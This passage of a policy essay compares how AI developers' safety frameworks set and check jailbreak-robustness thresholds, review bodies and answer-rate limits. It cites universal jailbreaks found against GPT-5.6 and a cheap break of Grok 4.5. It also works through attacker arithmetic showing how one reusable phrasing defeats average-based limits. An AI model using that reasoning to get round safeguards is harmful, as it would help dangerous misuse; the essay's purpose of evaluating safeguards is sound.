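OpenAI comes closest to measuring persistence. It lists red-teaming that identifies "success per resources" as one way to assess safeguards, which would show how much testers achieve with a given amount of time or money. It gives no figure, but it commits to identifying an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard it selects. It also promises to publish information about its safeguards for highly capable models, but it may redact or summarise this to protect safety or intellectual property, so outsiders may never see the thresholds.

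AISI leaves these choices to the developer but asks it to write them down. It suggests turning a usage rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from using it that way. Taken literally, that requirement is as absolute as the 100 per cent standard that Anthropic rejected. It becomes usable only when the developer specifies which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them, as AISI recommends.

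### When a jailbreak is acceptable

OpenAI can tolerate a working jailbreak because its framework offers three ways to show that a route to severe harm is closed:

- **Robustness:** attackers cannot get the dangerous help in the first place, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring:** if the model does help, OpenAI catches attackers before they cause an "unacceptable scale of harm".
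- **Trust-based access:** the people who have access will not use it to cause severe harm.

Each plausible known route needs at least one of these. The monitoring claim resembles Anthropic's view that brief breaches matter less, but Anthropic forecast how often a jailbreak would be publicly available, while OpenAI measures how far an attacker gets before someone intervenes. OpenAI's measure is closer to the actual danger, since a jailbreak that stays public for a month does little harm if everyone who uses it is banned within an hour. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because only OpenAI can see how quickly it catches people.

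OpenAI doesn't define an unacceptable scale of harm or the "acceptable time frame" in which it must act. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

Google and xAI ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google lists what it considers, including the effectiveness of the safeguards, the size of the release, past misuse and the protections on other companies' models. It says that its assessments will often be partly subjective and that mitigations should balance safety with innovation. xAI says it will add a safety margin but doesn't say how large.

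The rules of OpenAI and Google also depend on what competitors do. Both companies decide whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with a fixed baseline, which is the tools available in 2021 for OpenAI and a world without generative AI for Google. But when they decide whether the safeguards are good enough, both also consider the models that other companies have already released. A model can therefore count as dangerous compared with the tools of 2021 but need weaker safeguards because a competitor has released something similar.

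This is reasonable up to a point, since blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere protects few people. OpenAI may lower its requirements in response to a competitor only if it rigorously confirms what the competitor has done and judges that lowering them does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google has no such conditions, so its bar can fall whenever another company releases a weakly guarded model, without Google formally changing anything.

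None of the six documents sets a deadline for closing a jailbreak. xAI says it may temporarily shut down a system that would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, but doesn't say how quickly. The EU code's deadlines are for reporting. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, a developer has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A jailbreak that a tester finds and nobody uses would probably not trigger either deadline.

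In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues describe a faster schedule, in which a hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to cover newly found jailbreaks. None of the four companies commits to anything similar.

### Who can overrule the developer

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release a model. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did not give Anthropic's board that power.

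Meta names the responsible officials but is not entirely consistent about their powers. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk may approve a release, but in another, the Chief AI Officer must approve it. Google and xAI don't name anyone, so outsiders would not know whose judgement to question.

Of the six, only the EU rules let an outside body overrule the company. BCLP explains that developers who sign the code must report a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office before putting it on the market. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand information, gain access to models or order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

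Those powers could produce a more orderly process than the US order against Claude Fable 5, because officials would start with a written account of the safeguards. But officials would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was "acceptable", and the company would have proposed its own criteria for that.

AISI's principles give it no such power. They recommend that developers use third parties to gather or assess the evidence, share their justification for outside criticism, and consider publishing a redacted version. A developer could follow this advice and still release a model whose safeguards every reviewer considered inadequate.

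Some of the hardest decisions concern capability levels for which a company has not yet written a standard. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework specified no safeguards for "Critical" models, its highest capability level, and OpenAI promised to halt development of any such model until it had specified them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. A company that writes the standard only at that point faces the same temptation to be lenient as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

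### Two releases under these rules

AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, which makes it hard to argue that attackers could not get the model's help with hacking. The model may still have met OpenAI's standard, because the framework also allows OpenAI to rely on monitoring or on restricting access. To judge whether those measures are enough, an outsider would need to know how much an attacker with one of AISI's jailbreaks could accomplish before OpenAI noticed, which can't be inferred from how long AISI took to find the jailbreak.

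Meta initially rated Muse Spark "high risk" but later approved it for release. Meta first assesses a model without its safeguards, and it gave this rating because it could not rule out that, without them, Muse Spark would materially contribute to one of the catastrophic scenarios in its framework. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4.

The framework then required Meta to show that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and Meta concluded that they did. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (28 April 2026) says its layered protections reduce catastrophic risks "to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant.

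Meta later assessed a variant of the model. According to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta kept the high-risk rating for the version without safeguards, checked that the existing refusal mechanisms still worked, and again rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. It ran only some of its tests, chosen for a model used in Meta's own products without external tools.

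That limit is sensible, since an attacker can do less without tools, but it means the approval does not automatically extend to other uses. If Meta connected the model to tools, or sold access to developers who could connect their own, the earlier tests would be weaker evidence about the risk. Meta's framework requires an updated report when a model is deployed with more ways to act.

Meta defines "moderate or lower" as the level at which a model could not substantially contribute to any of Meta's catastrophic scenarios. This is a demanding standard on paper, and stricter than the "significant obstacles" in Anthropic's interpretation, because it concerns the help an attacker actually gets. Whether it is demanding in practice depends on the evidence Meta accepts, for which Meta gives figures.

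### Limits on harmful answers

Meta's example uses BioTIER, a set of biology questions from SecureBio that tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests. To be acceptable for release, a model must refuse or respond safely to at least 80 per cent of the questions when they are asked directly, and at least 40 per cent when someone uses jailbreaks from a "typical adversarial attack portfolio". Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier models or uses.

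A model could therefore answer up to 60 per cent of the questions unsafely under attack and still meet this criterion. A jailbreak that got answers to 60 per cent of harmful questions would count as universal under Anthropic's 2025 definition, which covered any that worked on most such questions. Attackers could also combine jailbreaks. If three jailbreaks each failed on an independent, random 40 per cent of questions, only 6.4 per cent would remain unanswered after all three. Several jailbreaks would probably fail on the same questions, so the actual share would be higher.

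A company that claims its model cannot substantially contribute to a biological attack should need better evidence than a 40 per cent pass mark. Besides these figures, though, Meta wants strong evidence that its safeguards withstand attack, and some unsafe answers may be too vague to help anyone.

xAI used to have a stricter-looking limit. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published that August, it promised to keep the answer rate below 1 in 20 on "restricted queries". It repeated the limit in December, in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), where it explained that the queries came from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions developed with SecureBio. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 no longer contains the limit. xAI now says only that it will proceed if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

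xAI did not specify whether its old limit applied with or without jailbreaks, as AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out. This was a serious gap, because a model that refuses 99 per cent of plain requests but answers every jailbroken one would pass if the limit applied without jailbreaks and fail badly if it applied with them.

Even a limit that includes jailbreaks can miss what matters. Suppose a tester has 50 dangerous questions and phrases each one in 25 ways, making 1,250 requests. The model answers 50 of them, or 4 per cent, so it meets a 1-in-20 limit. That result could come from very different safeguards:

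| Where the 50 answers come from | What a persistent attacker can get | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model always answers two of the questions and never answers the rest | Two answers | 50, asking each question once |
| Every request has an independent 4 per cent chance of success | All 50 answers | About 1,250 on average |
| One phrasing works on every question and the other 24 never work | All 50 answers | At most 74 |

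In the last case, the attacker rephrases one question until it works, which takes at most 25 requests, then uses the same phrasing to get the other 49 answers. At the pace of Anthropic's 2026 bug bounty, about 114 attempts an hour, this would take less than 40 minutes. The attacker in the second case would need about 11 hours and make some 1,200 failed requests, which would give the developer a much better chance of noticing.

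All three look equally safe by the average because it counts requests, while an attacker cares about how many questions eventually get answered. Meta's limit is a better test if the company applies it to each jailbreak separately, since a phrasing that works on every question would then exceed the limit. If Meta averages across all its jailbreaks, the result could hide one that always works among many that don't.

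Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting answers against time. The curve would level off at two answers in the first case and reach 50 in the other two, much sooner in the third. They also grade each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is compared with the unguarded model's, so a vague answer counts for less. But the resulting risk estimate depends on many uncertain assumptions about attackers, whereas anyone can calculate an answer rate.

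### What the number still gains

A numerical limit makes it clear when a company has failed. If xAI had applied its old limit to jailbroken requests and the model had answered 10 per cent of them, xAI would have broken its rule. Under the current text, xAI could judge the risk from the same result acceptable, and an outsider could only disagree with that judgement.

FAR.AI found that an attacker could break Grok 4.5's safeguards for less than $300. This would be strong evidence that the safeguards failed to meet a limit of 1 in 20 that included jailbreaks. But xAI had dropped the limit a few weeks before FAR.AI published the result, and its new framework doesn't specify how cheap an attack has to be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

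Outsiders need more than a percentage to check whether a company meets its limit. xAI's question set was internal, so outsiders could not repeat the test, and an edit to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted that xAI had not said whether it met the limit. The same critic called such thresholds "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence of safety. This is a fair criticism of relying on the number alone, but a company that misses even a weak limit has clearly failed its own test.

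The number of questions in the test also matters. If a model refuses all of 50 randomly chosen questions, its true answer rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A tester would need at least 59 refusals in a row to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 5 per cent. Testing 59 rewordings of one question would not be enough, because they are likely to succeed or fail together.

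Publishing the questions would let others check the result, but would also let a developer train its model to refuse those questions without making it safer in general. Meta reduces this risk by withholding some of its evaluations from the teams that train its models. An independent tester could also reduce it by keeping its questions secret and publishing the score, the number of questions and the jailbreaks it used. Outsiders would have to trust the tester, but would no longer have to rely only on the company whose release depends on the result.
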